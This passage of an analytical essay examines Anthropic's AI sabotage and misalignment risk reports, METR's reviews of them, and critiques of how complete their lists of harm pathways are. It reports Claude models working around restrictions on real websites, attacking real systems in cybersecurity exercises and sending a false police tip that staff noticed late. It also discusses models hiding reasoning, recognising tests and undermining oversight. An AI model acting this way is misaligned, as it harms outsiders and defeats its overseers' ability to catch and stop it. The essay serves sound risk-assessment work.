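The scope of the top claim changed more than the list did. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and excluded "honest mistakes" from that scope.

| Report | Scope | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Misaligned actions | Very low but not negligible |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Also innocent mistakes when the stakes are high | Very low but not negligible |
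| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Misaligned actions and their side effects, but not honest mistakes | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Misalignment, but not honest mistakes | Low |

Narrowing the top claim can make a list complete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, passes on an objection by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. An AI could carelessly start many other agents that turn out to be misaligned, but that carelessness would not count as misalignment under Anthropic's August definition. M's vanishing error runs would also fall outside that definition if no copy of M did anything objectionable. Anthropic can reasonably treat mistakes separately, but a company deciding whether to use a model needs an argument about them somewhere.

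### METR's reviews

METR reviewed both the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts, its internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. It also answered a checklist of assumptions that METR expected the argument to depend on. METR wanted to check these answers by interviewing employees who had not seen the answers, but managed only one interview.

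The checklist exposed a doubtful premise. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer with only the published text would have been unlikely to discover this.

METR had about three weeks for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor objections. METR published both versions of the review and recommends the one about the original report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, which METR hopes to replace with a right to redact sensitive information.

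In both reviews, METR agreed with the top claim and with the step from the pathways to that claim. It rated the reasoning and evidence for that step as sufficient, first with nine pathways and then with eight. Neither review describes a separate search for missing pathways, so these ratings are only weak evidence that the lists are complete.

METR did find a missing premise behind one of the pathways. The case that sabotage risk at other AI developers is low is much stronger if no other major developer uses Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. Anthropic stated this condition in the pilot, and METR wanted it restored in the Opus 4.6 report. The condition may not hold, since Anthropic expects major technology companies, including some other frontier developers, to use Opus 4.6 substantially.

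METR also objected that the pilot's second general claim was too vague. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, but used this to support conclusions that also depend on much simpler reasoning. A model that cannot conceal a long plan might still act on a simple motive without writing about it. METR also could not tell how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of the actions in two pathways, targeted sabotage and poisoned training data. Their difficulty matters because the general claims offer less protection if the actions are easy.

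Even when a report lists a pathway to harm, it can define that pathway too narrowly. In the pilot, Anthropic measured harm to safety research mainly by how long experiments take. METR pointed out that a model could also steer researchers toward less useful questions. The experiments would still run on time and give correct results, but the research would achieve less.

METR raised a similar objection to the original version of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to use inside the company, which left out misalignment that might begin among outside users and then spread into the company. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

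METR's main doubt about Opus 4.6 concerned claim 3. It was unsure whether the model could hide misaligned goals from the assessment, partly because the model might recognise that it was being tested. Without claim 3, the assessment's clean result in claim 2 means much less. METR thought this uncertainty weakened the arguments about diffuse poor work, poisoned training data and government decisions, which rely heavily on the assessment.

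METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

A later review was less favourable. In May 2026, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), which assessed another part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the risks of automated AI research. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

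### The August 2026 report

In the August report, Anthropic divides the risk into harm through the eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. The second branch ensures that the division leaves nothing out. That branch depends on "Threat modeling is sufficient", the completeness side-claim among the report's eight main claims.

Anthropic then divides the harm through the eight pathways by type of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive (appearing across a broad range of inputs), or unknown and so dependent on context that testing might miss it. For each type, the risk is the probability that the misalignment occurs, times the expected harm, times the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

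Mowshowitz accepts these formulas as true by definition, but the last one is exact only if the final fraction is weighted by harm. Suppose two kinds of misalignment are equally likely. One would do 1 unit of harm, and safeguards would prevent 90% of it. The other would do 99 units, and safeguards would prevent 10%. The average harm without safeguards is 50 units, and the simple average of the unprevented fractions is 50%, so multiplying them gives 25 units. The true average harm with safeguards is 44.6 units, because the safeguards prevent a smaller share of the larger harm.

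The factors can also depend on one another. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and thinks staff would be somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from it. Mowshowitz objects that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would already have failed to detect it. The probability that staff mitigate the harm must therefore be conditioned on that failure, which should make it much lower than usual.

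Several of the eight claims also depend on the premise that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Mowshowitz considers the eight pathways useful but rejects the claim that ruling them out rules out every other way harm could come. If Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight pathways in mind, their success against them is poor evidence that they would work against a ninth. Developers face the same problem when they test a model on questions from its training data.

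Anthropic could answer this by asking people who had no part in designing the safeguards to write new pathways. If the existing safeguards dealt with all ten new pathways, that would be encouraging. But if a quarter of all pathways were unprotected, even a random sample of ten would include none of the unprotected ones about one time in eighteen.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote. The report contains a review by Claude, but relying on that is like relying on M to find its own hazards.

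### Incidents as a test of the lists

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The invented police tip was one of these cases.

None of the lists has a clear place for the tip. The closest pathway is about government decisions, but Anthropic had in mind a model that officials use so widely that it shapes what their leaders read. The pathway about leaks covers real information, but the tip was false. The tip would have to go under "other pathways".

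A pathway missing from the list does not refute the completeness premise, because Anthropic claims only that its pathways are representative of the routes to catastrophe. Anthropic rated the effect of the October cases as minimal, so they do not contradict the top claim. It had also excluded Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the tip, from the pilot's scope.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed earlier incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It judged the actions misaligned, but found that the models had always been trying to solve the exercise and had never tried to conceal the evidence. The incidents therefore do not show that Claude has lasting dangerous goals, and a claim that it has none could be true without ruling out such attacks.

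The setting was also unexpected. Anthropic's pathways focus on models in use at Anthropic, other developers and governments, and its reports use evaluations mainly as evidence about what might happen there. In these incidents, the evaluations themselves affected the outside world. Top claim C has a similar omission, because it covers M only with the permissions in the deployment plan. If staff gave M wider permissions for a test during the same six months, the claim would not cover any resulting damage.

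The incidents are stronger evidence against the premise that staff will notice misbehavior in time. The August report covers events up to July 15, 2026. Claude sent the false tip three days later, and nobody had noticed it in the company's logs by the time the report came out. Mowshowitz had raised the same concern about three earlier incidents in which Claude hacked real websites, because Anthropic discovered them only in a retrospective review.

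Late detection may be enough if staff can still undo the harm. For harm they can't undo, the premise has to be that they will notice before it happens or while they can still stop it. Finding a false tip after ten weeks does not support that premise.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). In September, it still considered such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were less serious, but some came from internal use, and the police tip had nothing to do with a cyberattack.

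The next list should therefore include harm to outsiders by a model trying to complete its assigned task. Evidence about hidden goals would do little to show that this risk is low. Anthropic would need evidence about which outside systems the model can reach and whether staff can stop it before the damage becomes permanent.
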